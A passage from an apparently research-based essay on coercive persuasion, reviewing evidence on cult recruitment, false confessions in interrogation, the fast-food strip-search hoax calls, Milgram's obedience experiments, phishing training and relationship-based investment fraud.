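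The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a different version of the theory in the 1990s. He thought brainwashing mattered mainly for keeping members, because it makes leaving more emotionally painful. A group could recruit people by ordinary persuasion and still trap some of them later. On this view, the share of guests who join is weak evidence for or against brainwashing, and the important evidence is how hard committed members find it to leave.

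Barker and the other scholars who signed the 1987 brief rejected Singer's theory and proposed to judge coercion by what most people do in the same situation. By this test, mugging is coercive because most people pay when a mugger holds a knife to their throats. Most people walk past a beggar, so begging is not coercive. The workshops were much more like begging, since more than nine in ten guests did not join. Anthony and Robbins also objected to a model that treats psychological pressure as fully equivalent to physical captivity.

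High leaving rates are a problem for Zablocki's version as well as Singer's. The brief quotes a former member's estimate that the United States had about 20,000 ex-members, of whom outsiders had forcibly removed only several hundred. The rest had presumably left on their own, though the estimate doesn't show how hard it was for them to leave.

The two sides also disagreed about whose testimony to trust. Singer relied largely on interviews with former members, including 260 from the Unification Church. In 1979 she reported that at least 75% of the former cult members she had interviewed had not left voluntarily. Many had been through deprogramming, in which people hired by a member's parents typically abducted the member, held them for several days and argued against the group. Molko left after three days of this, and deprogrammers also persuaded Leal to leave.

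Deprogrammers commonly told their captives that the group had brainwashed them. In the surveys the brief cites, most deprogrammed members said they had joined because of coercive persuasion, while almost nobody who left voluntarily said so. Singer may therefore have been hearing the deprogrammers' explanation. People who left on their own are not a neutral sample either, because their group had less influence over them than over those who stayed.

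### The psychologists' association and the courts

In the mid-1980s the APA asked Singer to lead a task force on Deceptive and Indirect Methods of Persuasion and Control, known as DIMPAC. In February 1987, before ruling on her report, the APA signed the brief against her theory. It moved to withdraw its name the next month, and later said that its reasons were procedural and that it had never found the brief inaccurate.

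The association's ethics board rejected Singer's DIMPAC report that May. In its memo, the American Psychological Association's *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987), the board wrote that the report lacked "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach. One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that psychologists did not know much about techniques of persuasion and control and should admit it. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, complained of sweeping conclusions in a field with no good, hard data. The board did not endorse Singer's opponents either, because it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

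In 1988 the California court also left the scientific question open. It ruled that Molko and Leal could pursue their fraud claims, because experts disagreed about brainwashing and a trial would have to establish what had happened to them. The court put much more weight on the deception. It reasoned that someone who enters a monastery knows they are submitting to strong influence, whereas Molko and Leal said they had not known what they were joining.

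Singer's theory did worse in *United States v. Fishman* (1990). Federal prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman with defrauding courts through false claims in shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity and wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The court required an expert's theory to be generally accepted in its field. Each side submitted about the same number of statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, and neither of the main professional associations had endorsed the theory. The judge excluded all of Ofshe's testimony but allowed Singer to give her opinion of Fishman's mental state, as long as she did not base it on thought reform.

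Later judges relied on the ruling, which concerned acceptance among experts. The judge did not find that coercion without force is impossible, and he rejected the prosecutors' claim that Lifton and Schein had considered physical force essential. Schein had applied his model wherever physical, social or psychological forces keep someone from leaving. Lifton, however, had written in 1987 that cults were not primarily a psychiatric problem.

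### Were the few who joined coerced?

The low joining rates refute the claim that the workshops were irresistible, but they are much less informative about the people who did join. A 10% rate could mean that one guest in ten was certain to join and the others never would, or that every guest had a one-in-ten chance. The workshop would be irresistible to a small minority in the first case and a weak influence on everyone in the second. The attack success rate of a jailbreak is ambiguous in the same way when researchers average it over many different requests.

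Barker and the other signatories partly accepted this point, agreeing that if experts could identify a type of person who usually joined, the workshops might count as coercive for that type. They added that what these people shared might be a desire for religion or community, in which case joining could be a reasonable choice. Singer and Benson had not identified any such type.

The evidence does not support the popular picture of recruits as weak-minded. Barker found that the people who might seem most vulnerable to persuasion tended not to join. A 1979 study tested more than 50 members of various cults and found no sign that they were unable to make sound decisions, though it found a strong "ideological hunger". People could still be temporarily susceptible. Molko had finished law school without a plan, and Leal was unhappy at her university, but two people who later sued are not a representative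 sample.

The comparison between beggars and muggers also fails for individuals. If a man makes a vague threat and only one passer-by in ten is frightened enough to pay, he has still coerced that one. The test is what happened to the person who gave in. Molko was clearly deceived for twelve days. The evidence that he could not choose afterwards is weaker, since nobody locked him in and he later studied for and sat the California bar exam, though he had little contact with anyone who might have argued the other side.

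Barker's and Galanter's figures cannot be used to separate the effect of deception from that of the church's teachings and companionship. A better study would have chosen at random which guests learned the church's name before the workshop. If far fewer of the informed guests had joined, deception would explain much of the church's success, whereas similar numbers would mean that the teachings and companionship explained more of it.

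Research on domestic abuse offers a way to study long-term members without measuring free will. Researchers use the term coercive control for a pattern of isolation, monitoring and rules that one person uses to restrict another's life. England and Wales made such behaviour a crime in intimate and family relationships in 2015. Some sociologists have applied research on violent families to religious groups, since both can keep people in places where abuse continues for years. An investigator can ask who controls a member's money, whether the member can see relatives alone, and what happens to people who try to leave. These questions suit long-term members better than weekend guests, most of whom went home.

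## Interrogation: false confessions in the laboratory and the police station

The Unification Church's recruiters had days or weeks to win over a guest, and most guests still went home. A police interrogator may have only a few hours, but the suspect is often not free to leave, and the interrogator wants only a confession, not a change of faith. Innocent people sometimes confess under questioning. Researchers can study false confessions more closely than religious conversion because they can know what happened, either from DNA evidence years later or because they accused volunteers of something that never took place.

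Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, sort false confessions into three types. Some people volunteer them without any pressure, as about 200 did after the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932. Others comply just to get out of the room, and a third group internalise the accusation and come to believe they may be guilty. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother dead in 1973. After hours of questioning, police told him he had failed an infallible lie-detector test. He first said the test was giving him doubts, then that it looked as if he had done it, and later described a vivid memory of cutting her throat with a razor. A jury convicted him, but the authorities released and exonerated him soon afterwards.

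### The crashed computer

In 1996 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tried to reproduce all of this on a small scale. They told students that the study was about reaction times. An accomplice posing as another student read out letters, either slowly or very fast, and the participant typed them. The experimenter had warned the participant not to touch the ALT key, because this would crash the program and lose the data. After a minute the computer crashed, as Kassin and Kiechel had arranged, and the experimenter accused the participant of pressing the key. Nobody had pressed it, and participants at first denied doing so.

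In half the sessions the accomplice then said she had seen the participant press the key, and in the other half she said she had not seen what happened. The experimenter wrote out a short confession and asked the participant to sign it. Signing would supposedly lead to a telephone call from the professor in charge.

Of the 75 students, 69% signed. The false witness raised the rate from 48% to 94%. To find out whether the students believed what they had signed, Kassin and Kiechel had a stranger in the waiting area ask them what had happened. They counted students who told the stranger that they had hit the key, but not those who said that someone had accused them of it. By this test, 28% had come to believe they were guilty. When the experimenter brought the students back and asked them to reconstruct the moment, 9% invented details of how they had hit the key.

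The results varied widely between conditions. When the typing was slow and there was no witness, 35% signed but nobody came to believe the accusation. When the typing was fast and the accomplice claimed to have seen the mistake, everyone signed, 65% believed the accusation and 35% invented details. Someone typing fast has only a hazy memory of which keys they pressed, so a confident witness can easily convince them that they made the mistake.

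### Higher costs and a less likely mistake

An accidental keystroke is easy to admit. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, objected that the accusation was so plausible that many of the students may not have known whether they were guilty. Most real suspects are accused of a deliberate act and know whether they did it. The students may also have assumed, like the volunteers who reached for Orne and Evans's snake, that a university experiment would not harm them.

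Later experiments gave confessing more serious consequences. Kassin and colleagues report that false evidence still increased confessions when signing cost participants money, and that it led innocent students to admit to cheating in breach of a university honour code. In a 2009 experiment by Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade, participants watched doctored video of themselves stealing from the bank in a computerised gambling game. All of them confessed, and most came to believe they had stolen the money.

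A 2023 meta-analysis by Catlin and colleagues combined experiments of this kind. The odds of a false confession, meaning the number of people who confess divided by the number who do not, were 2.88 times as high with false evidence as with direct questioning. At that ratio, if 20% of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 42% would confess when presented with false evidence.

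A bluff, which should frighten only the guilty, can also lead innocent people to confess. Interrogators who bluff mention evidence that is still to come, such as a sample at the laboratory, without claiming that it points to the suspect. Innocent participants were more likely to confess to crashing the computer when the experimenter said that it had recorded their keystrokes, apparently because they expected the recording to clear them later.

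Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, made the mistake less likely by using the Escape key, which sits in a corner of the keyboard, and having a member of staff watch the participants as they worked. The 88 students came to the laboratory twice, about a week apart. On the second visit, half of them slept there for eight hours and the other half stayed awake all night. In the morning, each student read a statement about their time in the laboratory, which said that they had pressed Escape on their first visit and spoiled the data.

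| | Rested students | Students kept awake |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 18% | 50% |
| Signed after one or two requests | 39% | 68% |

The sleepless students had 4.5 times the odds of signing at the first request, although fewer than three times as many of them signed. Asking again more than doubled the number of rested students who signed, so repeated attempts on one target can matter for people as well as for language models. Lack of sleep had the largest effect on students who had earlier given quick, wrong answers to puzzles that needed a second thought. Differences in mood did not explain the result, and Frenda and colleagues suggest that tired people are worse at foreseeing consequences and resisting impulses.

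The students did not know what would happen if they signed, and nobody tested whether they believed the statement. Some may have signed only because they were too tired to argue. All of the students were innocent, so the experiment cannot show whether a tired suspect's confession is less trustworthy than a rested suspect's.

### Maximisation, minimisation and what a confession is worth

American interrogators often use the Reid technique, which the former police officer John Reid developed in the 1940s. The investigator first interviews a suspect and looks for signs of lying, such as slouching or looking away, but these signs are unreliable. In experiments, ordinary people correctly tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and training and experience help little. Some innocent suspects will therefore go on to the second stage, in which the interrogator already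 presumes they are guilty.

The second stage combines two kinds of pressure. In maximisation, the interrogator frightens the suspect by stating the accusation as a certainty, cutting off denials and stressing how serious the situation is. The interrogator may also cite false evidence, such as a fingerprint that does not exist. In minimisation, the interrogator offers sympathy and excuses, for instance that the victim provoked the attack or that it was an accident. The suspect is then left to choose between a shameful version of the crime and a forgivable one, both of which involve admitting guilt. The interrogator does not openly promise leniency, but people who read such remarks usually infer that a confession would bring a lighter sentence. American courts generally exclude confessions obtained by promising leniency but admit those that followed minimisation.

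Russano and colleagues tested whether hinting at leniency has the same effect as promising it. They paired each participant with an accomplice posing as a fellow student, and the two solved some logic problems together and others alone. In the guilty condition, the accomplice asked for help with a problem that the participant was supposed to solve alone, and most participants gave her the answer. In the innocent condition, she did not ask. The experimenter, who did not know the condition, later accused the participant of sharing answers and said that the professor might treat this as cheating.

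Some participants heard minimising remarks, for example that they surely had not realised how serious the matter was. Some received an offer that they could settle the matter quickly by signing and coming back for an unpaid session, but if they refused to sign, the professor would come in and deal with it. The rest heard both the remarks and the offer, or neither.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Ratio of the two rates |
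|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

An interrogator who looked only at the guilty would choose both tactics, because they nearly double the number of confessions. The ratio in the last column shows the cost. It measures how strongly a confession points to guilt, and it works by multiplication:

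odds of guilt after a confession = odds of guilt before it × ratio

If half of all suspects are guilty, about 88% of those who confess would be guilty when the interrogator uses neither tactic, compared with 67% when the interrogator uses both. If the police are less careful about whom they question, and only one suspect in five is guilty, the figures fall to 66% and 34%, so most confessions obtained with both tactics would come from innocent people.

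The exact ratios are uncertain. Each condition had only about 37 innocent participants, so the 6% in the first row represents about two people, and two more false confessions would have cut the ratio almost in half. The tactics' effects on the guilty and on the innocent also did not differ significantly. There is stronger evidence that each tactic increased confessions overall. The ratio can fall even if a tactic works equally well on both groups, because once most guilty people have confessed, few are left to persuade.

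Minimisation may also be less gentle than it sounds. Innocent participants rated the pressure to sign at 5.2 out of 10 when the experimenter minimised the offence and 3.5 when he did not. Among guilty participants, the difference was not significant.

### Memories of a crime that never happened

Shaw and Porter (2015), in *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, tried to persuade students that they had committed theft, assault or assault with a weapon between the ages of 11 and 14, and that the police had become involved. None of the experiments above asked anyone to remember a serious crime. Shaw and Porter chose only students whose caregivers had reported in a questionnaire that the student had committed no such crime and had no contact with the police.

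Each student had three interviews of about 40 minutes, roughly a week apart. The interviewer began with a real event from the questionnaire, which made her more credible. She then described the invented crime as something the caregiver had also reported, and included true details such as the name of a friend from that time. Nobody remembered the crime at first. She told the students that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough, led them through imagining the scene, and asked them to practise every night at home. When they failed to remember, she seemed disappointed but sympathetic.

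By the third interview, Shaw and Porter classified 21 of the 30 students in the crime group (70%) as having a false memory of the crime. To qualify, a student had to give at least ten details and say afterwards that they had believed the event was real. Of the 20 students told they had committed an assault, 11 described their dealings with the police in elaborate detail, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Can Be Convinced They Committed a Crime That Never Happened*.

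Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, thought that this definition mixed memory with belief. A person can accept that something happened, and even guess how it went, without feeling that they remember it. Two trained judges reread the interviews. They reproduced the 70% exactly with the original rules, but under two established schemes that separate memory from belief, only 26% to 30% of the students had false memories. Another 43% had accepted the story, or pictured it, without seeming to remember it. More than 300 members of the public read a selection of the transcripts, and their view of what counts as remembering was much closer to the stricter schemes.

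The lower figure is the better estimate of false memory, and it fits an earlier analysis of 423 reports from similar experiments, which found false memories in 22%. The higher figure still matters for police interrogation, because a suspect who believes the accusation without remembering the crime may confess to it. The students had much less reason than a suspect to resist, because they faced no punishment and had heard the story from a researcher who claimed to be quoting their parents.

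Psychologists explain such errors partly as failures of source monitoring, the ability to track where a thought or memory came from. An image the interviewer suggested can later feel like part of the student's own past. How long the error lasts varies greatly. The five teenagers who confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park in 1989 retracted their confessions almost at once. In the Beatrice Six case in Nebraska, a police psychologist suggested to suspects that they had repressed memories of a murder. DNA evidence cleared all six about 20 years later, but two of them still had vivid "memories" of committing the murder.

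### Eleven hours in Norfolk

In July 1997 someone raped and murdered a young woman in Norfolk, Virginia, and the police took in her neighbour, a sailor named Danial Williams, for questioning. Detectives told him that he had failed a polygraph test, though he had passed. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (Krizan and Curran, 2024) recounts that he confessed between five and six in the morning, after 11 hours of interrogation. His description of the killing did not match the autopsy, and he changed it when the police questioned him again.

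Williams's DNA did not match the evidence either. The police decided he must have had accomplices and got confessions from three more men. The DNA eventually matched a different man, Omar Ballard, who said he had acted alone. By then Williams had pleaded guilty to avoid a possible death sentence. The governor of Virginia pardoned all four men in 2017.

The Norfolk interrogation combined false evidence, isolation and a night without sleep, which researchers usually study one at a time in the laboratory. It was also far longer than a typical interrogation, which 631 North American investigators estimated in a survey at 1.6 hours on average. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo studied 125 proven false confessions, and in the 47 cases with recorded times, the interrogations averaged 16.3 hours, including any breaks.

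Long interrogations probably wear people down. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* sets out one explanation, that resisting pressure uses up a limited supply of self-control, though psychologists dispute whether such a supply exists. But the comparison of hours exaggerates the effect, because a guilty suspect may confess early and end the interrogation, while an innocent one prolongs it by holding out.

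False confessions are common among known wrongful convictions. The National Registry of Exonerations lists more than 3,600 exonerations in the United States from 1989 to 2024. Of the people exonerated, 13% had confessed, and the share was 23% in homicide cases. False confessions by the defendant or a co-defendant contributed to nearly 30% of the wrongful convictions overturned by DNA evidence that are recorded by the Innocence Project, an American legal organisation. A newer European registry has 136 cases from 20 countries, and 37% of the cases involved false confessions.

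These figures do not measure how many confessions are false, or how many innocent people confess when police question them, because the registries leave out innocent people who were never cleared and those whom the police released before trial. Research has not filled this gap. The review *False Confessions* counted 130 experimental studies and 89 surveys, but only 11 studies that analysed real cases or interrogations.

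### Measuring suggestibility under questioning

People differ in how easily they give way to an interrogator. The Icelandic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, a former police officer, developed the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales in the 1980s to measure this. The tester reads out a short story, asks the person to recall it, and then asks 20 questions about it. Fifteen of the questions are misleading because they assume something that was not in the story. The Yield score is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with.

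The tester then says firmly that the person has made mistakes and must answer all the questions again, more accurately. The number of answers that change, called Shift, measures how far the person changes their account under criticism. Yield measures how far they accept false information. The total of the two scores ranges from 0 to 35.

Studies have found little relation between this kind of suggestibility and the kind that hypnotists measure. A person who readily feels an arm rise at a hypnotist's suggestion is not necessarily more likely to give in to a detective. Gudjonsson measures compliance with a separate questionnaire.

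A high score can support an argument that a confession is unreliable, but it cannot prove the confession false. The test involves a story about strangers, and the person has nothing to lose by getting it wrong. A low score is not much reassurance, since every student in Kassin and Kiechel's harshest condition signed a false confession.

### Interviewing without pressing for a confession

Britain changed how police question suspects after several notorious miscarriages of justice. In 1972 London police got three boys to confess to arson, and two of them to killing Maxwell Confait. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions three years later. The resulting reforms took effect in England and Wales in 1986. Police must now record interviews, allow a detained suspect eight hours of continuous rest in every 24, and provide an independent adult to support young or vulnerable suspects.

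Many officers went on seeking confessions much as before. After the wrongful convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six for terrorist bombings, police worked with psychologists and lawyers on a new method, PEACE, which they introduced in 1992. The letters stand for preparation and planning, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluate. The interviewer explains the purpose of the interview, asks the suspect for a full account, and checks it against the evidence. The interviewer can persist and point out contradictions, but is supposed to keep an open mind about the suspect's guilt.

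Recordings from England show less confrontation since the change, but they do not show how many false confessions PEACE has prevented, because the true number is unknown and other rules changed as well. Experiments offer better evidence. In the 2023 meta-analysis, the odds of a false confession were 4.34 times as high with false evidence as with questioning designed to gather information. Other pooled experiments suggest that information-gathering methods produce fewer false confessions than accusation and as many true ones, sometimes more, so police do not seem to need the riskier tactics to catch the guilty.

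Several other countries have adopted versions of PEACE. In 2021 an international group of experts published the Méndez Principles, named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations special rapporteur on torture. The principles recommend interviews that build rapport, respect the suspect's legal rights and seek accurate information instead of a confession. They do not bind governments, although they draw on binding human rights law.

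American law has moved more slowly. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a confession that police had obtained partly by lying about what another suspect had said, and police in most of the country may still lie to adults about evidence. Since 2021 several states have restricted the deception of young suspects. Kassin and colleagues counted about 30 states that required police to record interrogations for at least some crimes. They recommend limiting the length of interrogations and banning both false evidence and minimisation that implies leniency. In 2017 Wicklander-Zulawski, a large American firm that trains interrogators, stopped teaching the Reid technique, citing the risk of false confessions.

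## Impersonated authority: the strip-search phone calls

The Norfolk detectives lied to their suspects about the evidence, but they were real police officers. Between 1994 and 2004, a man pretending to be a police officer telephoned fast-food restaurants and shops across the United States. He told whoever was in charge that someone there had stolen something or was hiding drugs, and asked them to detain and search the suspect. Managers who believed him strip-searched their employees, and some calls led to sexual assault.

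### Mount Washington, April 2004

The best-documented call, described in the Kentucky Court of Appeals' *McDonald's Corporation vs. Ogborn (Louise), et al* (2009), reached a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, just before 5 p.m. on a Friday. Donna Summers, an assistant manager, answered. The caller described a young female employee and said she had stolen a purse or wallet. Summers thought the description fitted Louise Ogborn, who was 18 and had just finished a shift. The caller let Ogborn choose between being searched in the office and being arrested and searched at the police station, and she agreed to the office search.

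The demands grew in small steps. According to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006), Ogborn first emptied her pockets and handed over her car keys and phone. The caller then had Summers take all of Ogborn's clothes, which left her with only a small apron. Summers needed to get back to a busy restaurant, so the caller told her to find a man to watch Ogborn. She brought in Jason Bradley, a cook, and the caller told him to make Ogborn drop the apron. Bradley refused, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable and went back to work, but he did not call the police.

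The caller then asked Summers whether she was married and persuaded her to send for her fiancé, Walter Nix. For nearly two hours Nix did as the caller told him. He made Ogborn exercise naked, beat her and finally sexually assaulted her. She objected throughout and asked to leave.

After Nix had gone, Summers asked Thomas Simms, a maintenance man, to take over. Simms refused to follow the caller's instructions, and he and several colleagues decided that the call was a fraud. Summers phoned her own manager, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and learned that the manager had been asleep. By then Ogborn had been in the office for more than three hours.

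Bradley and Simms both objected to what the caller wanted, and Simms also came to doubt who the caller was. Neither had taken part in the earlier, milder steps, which may have made it easier to refuse. But Nix had not taken part in them either, so gradual escalation cannot fully explain why he obeyed.

### The trials

Nix pleaded guilty to charges that included sexual abuse and unlawful imprisonment, and received five years in prison. Summers lost her job, entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour and received probation. In an Alford plea, the defendant accepts that there is enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt.

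Detectives traced the call to a supermarket pay phone in Florida. They concluded from shop camera footage that David Stewart, a guard at a private prison, had bought the calling card. His lawyer argued that the detectives had the wrong man, and in 2006 a jury acquitted Stewart of all charges. By then, nobody had reported another such call since his arrest in June 2004.

Ogborn sued McDonald's, and a jury awarded her about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. Summers, who argued that the company should have warned her, won $1.1 million. An appeals court upheld Ogborn's award but cut the punitive part of Summers's from $1 million to $400,000, as ABA Journal's *Appeals Court OKs $5M in Punitives for Victim of Phone Hoax* reports. McDonald's then settled for an undisclosed sum, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010).

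The lawsuit was largely about what McDonald's had known. The court held that the evidence supported the conclusion that managers at headquarters knew about the calls and consciously decided not to warn restaurants. The company disputed this. In ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, it quotes a passage from its training manual that forbids searches and explains that no legitimate police force would request one. None of the Mount Washington employees ABC News interviewed remembered seeing the warning.

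### How many calls failed

The caller succeeded more than 30 times at McDonald's restaurants alone. More than 70 calls to businesses in 30 states are known, and there were probably others. The Associated Press' *Hoax involving strip-search calls crosses country* explains that embarrassed restaurant officials often avoided publicity and police did not connect the cases until about 2003.

Nobody knows how many calls failed. The legal blog Overlawyered states that the man would call dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him, but gives no source. Police in Massachusetts were looking for a man who had called three Wendy's restaurants in one day, so he could certainly make several attempts quickly. If 70 calls succeeded, his success rate would be 70% out of 100 calls but only 1% out of 7,000. The calls therefore show that some managers will obey a stranger who claims to be a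 police officer, but not how likely a typical manager is to do so.

### Milgram's shock experiments

Expert witnesses in Ogborn's case agreed that a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority explained the events. Authority is also one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. The best-known evidence for an instinct to obey authority comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram began at Yale University in 1961. Milgram recorded how many participants refused to obey.

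Milgram told participants that they were taking part in a study of memory and learning. Each participant acted as a teacher, and an actor in the next room played a learner. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, an experimenter told the teacher to press the next of 30 switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but he cried out as the voltage rose, demanded at 150 volts to be released, and eventually stopped responding. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, which began with a polite request to continue and ended with a statement that the teacher had no choice. In one standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

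That rate of 65% depended heavily on how the experiment was set up. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. People obeyed less when the experimenter was further away or inconsistent, and when others in the room urged them to stop. When Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants reached 450 volts, and some gave weaker shocks than they claimed. When two experimenters contradicted each other, nobody reached 450 volts, and almost everyone stopped as soon as the disagreement began.

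The telephone result makes the caller's success look surprising. One likely reason is that his failures are missing from the count. Another is that, although the caller reached Summers only by phone, Ogborn faced Summers in person, and the court noted that Ogborn's supervisors had real authority over her. The caller had also removed the most obvious source of contradiction by claiming that the store's manager was already on the line and supported him. When Summers finally spoke to the manager, the deception collapsed.

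Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full experiment. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) tested 70 adults and stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first protested. In its basic condition, 70% were prepared to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Of Milgram's participants who continued past 150 volts, 79% went on to the end. If the same share of Burger's participants who were prepared to continue had done so, about 55% of those in the basic condition would have reached 450 volts.

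In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) ran another shortened version in Poland. Of 40 participants who only tested the learner, 90% pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. Another 40 first taught him the material, which might make them feel partly responsible for his mistakes, and 77.5% of them pressed all ten. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experimenter had to urge the second group on more often. For ethical reasons, they left out the learner's final demand for release, so their rates may be higher than they would have been in Burger's version.

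Critics doubt that these rates are good evidence about human nature. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites historical research suggesting that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience. Participants may also have trusted a university not to let anyone come to harm, which was Orne's objection to the acid experiments. Some later experiments partly avoided this problem by using real shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed. They could still have assumed that a laboratory would keep the shocks within safe limits, whereas Summers and Nix were not in an experiment and could see Ogborn's distress.

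### Why participants obeyed

Milgram thought that people who obey can enter what he called an agentic state. They no longer see their actions as their own, but see themselves as instruments of someone else, whom they hold responsible. They may be very distressed about what they are doing and still feel unable to stop.

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, reject this account. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who pooled Milgram's results.) They argue that people harm others because they identify with an authority who presents the harm as virtuous. On their view, Milgram's participants continued because they believed in science and saw the experimenter as its representative. Participants who identified more with the learner stopped.

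The four replies offer some support for this view. If participants were just carrying out commands, the last reply, which most resembled an order, should have worked best. Instead it led participants to refuse, while the politer replies usually worked. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram, answer that a polite request from a professor can feel like an order. The last reply also contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time, which gave them a separate reason to refuse.

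Haslam, Reicher and a colleague also asked people to read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how far each would make a participant identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions where readers expected more identification with the experimenter. *Shock Treatment* acknowledges that this evidence is limited, because the estimates came long after the events and Milgram never measured identification. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that in one of the versions with the most obedience, experts expected participants to identify more with the learner. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test, which makes devotion to science a less convincing explanation.

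The agentic state also has problems as an explanation. When Milgram asked participants afterwards to divide the responsibility, those who had obeyed fully gave the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. They might have felt differently while pressing the switches. In the more recent experiments with real shocks, people felt less responsible and less in control when they followed orders than when they chose freely, which fits Milgram's account better.

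A simpler explanation is that people dislike confronting someone face to face. Grzyb and Dolinski report that, on average, 54.6% of participants obeyed to the end in versions of the experiment where stopping meant defying the experimenter directly, compared with 11.3% where it did not. This cannot fully explain what happened in Mount Washington, because Summers could have hung up on the caller.

The two people who obeyed the caller described the experience differently. Summers told ABC News that she had believed she was doing the right thing, which fits Haslam and Reicher's account. Nix told the court that the caller seemed to have control of his mind, which sounds more like the agentic state. Both had strong reasons to present themselves favourably, so their descriptions are weak evidence for either theory.

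### Phishing tests and training

Base rates are easier to find for phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that appears to come from a trusted source, usually to steal a password or install harmful software. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks, so researchers can count the people who ignore the message as well as those who click.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received about one fake phishing email a month. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees who clicked a link in one of the emails saw a lesson about phishing if they were in a training group, or only an error page if they were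 in the control group.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Across all ten emails, the trained groups failed on average only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

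Repeated attempts fooled many more people. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. The average email fooled about 12.7% of its recipients. If every employee had been equally likely to click on each email, roughly 64% would have clicked at least once, given the number of emails they received. The actual figure was lower partly because some employees clicked repeatedly.

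*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied such repeat clickers among 19,341 university employees who were sent up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. But the click and the lesson that followed it also seem to have raised the chance of another click, by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that appealed to emotion and explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed this effect.

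Training does so little partly because few people read it. In San Diego, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the lesson. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other findings are mixed. Rozema and Davis (2025) reproduced earlier work on a large scale and reached the conclusion in their title, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility fell by 52% over six to eight months in an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. A fall over time is harder to interpret than a difference from an untrained group, because it could occur if a few of the later emails were less convincing. In San Diego, the most effective email fooled about 17 times as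 many recipients as the least effective one.

A click is also only the first step in a fraud. In Hydari and colleagues' data, 12.5% of emails led to a click, but in tests that measured whether people then entered a password or similar details, 3% did.

### Investment fraud built on a relationship

A phishing email needs to deceive someone for only a few seconds, but other frauds last for months, during which the fraudster gradually leads the victim to believe a false account of what is going on. In a common version, a stranger makes contact through a dating site or a text message that seems to have reached the wrong number. The two exchange messages every day, and a friendship or romance develops. The stranger says little about money at first, but eventually mentions doing well in cryptocurrency and offers to help the victim try it.

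The victim opens an account on a trading website that the fraudsters control and deposits a small sum. The balance appears to grow. If the victim asks for some money back, the fraudsters may pay it, because a successful withdrawal looks like good evidence that investing more is safe. The victim may then put in more, perhaps from savings or borrowing. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the fraudsters first demand payment of a supposed tax or fee. Paying can seem reasonable to someone who believes the account holds several times as much.

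By this stage, the companion, the account balance and the website's support staff all appear to confirm one another, although the same group controls them all. The fraudster may also warn that banks and relatives do not understand this kind of investment, so that their objections seem to confirm what the companion said. The Unification Church's recruiters likewise prepared Molko for his parents' opposition. But Molko came to accept a new set of religious beliefs, whereas a fraud victim needs only to accept false information about a person and an account.

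### Acting on false information

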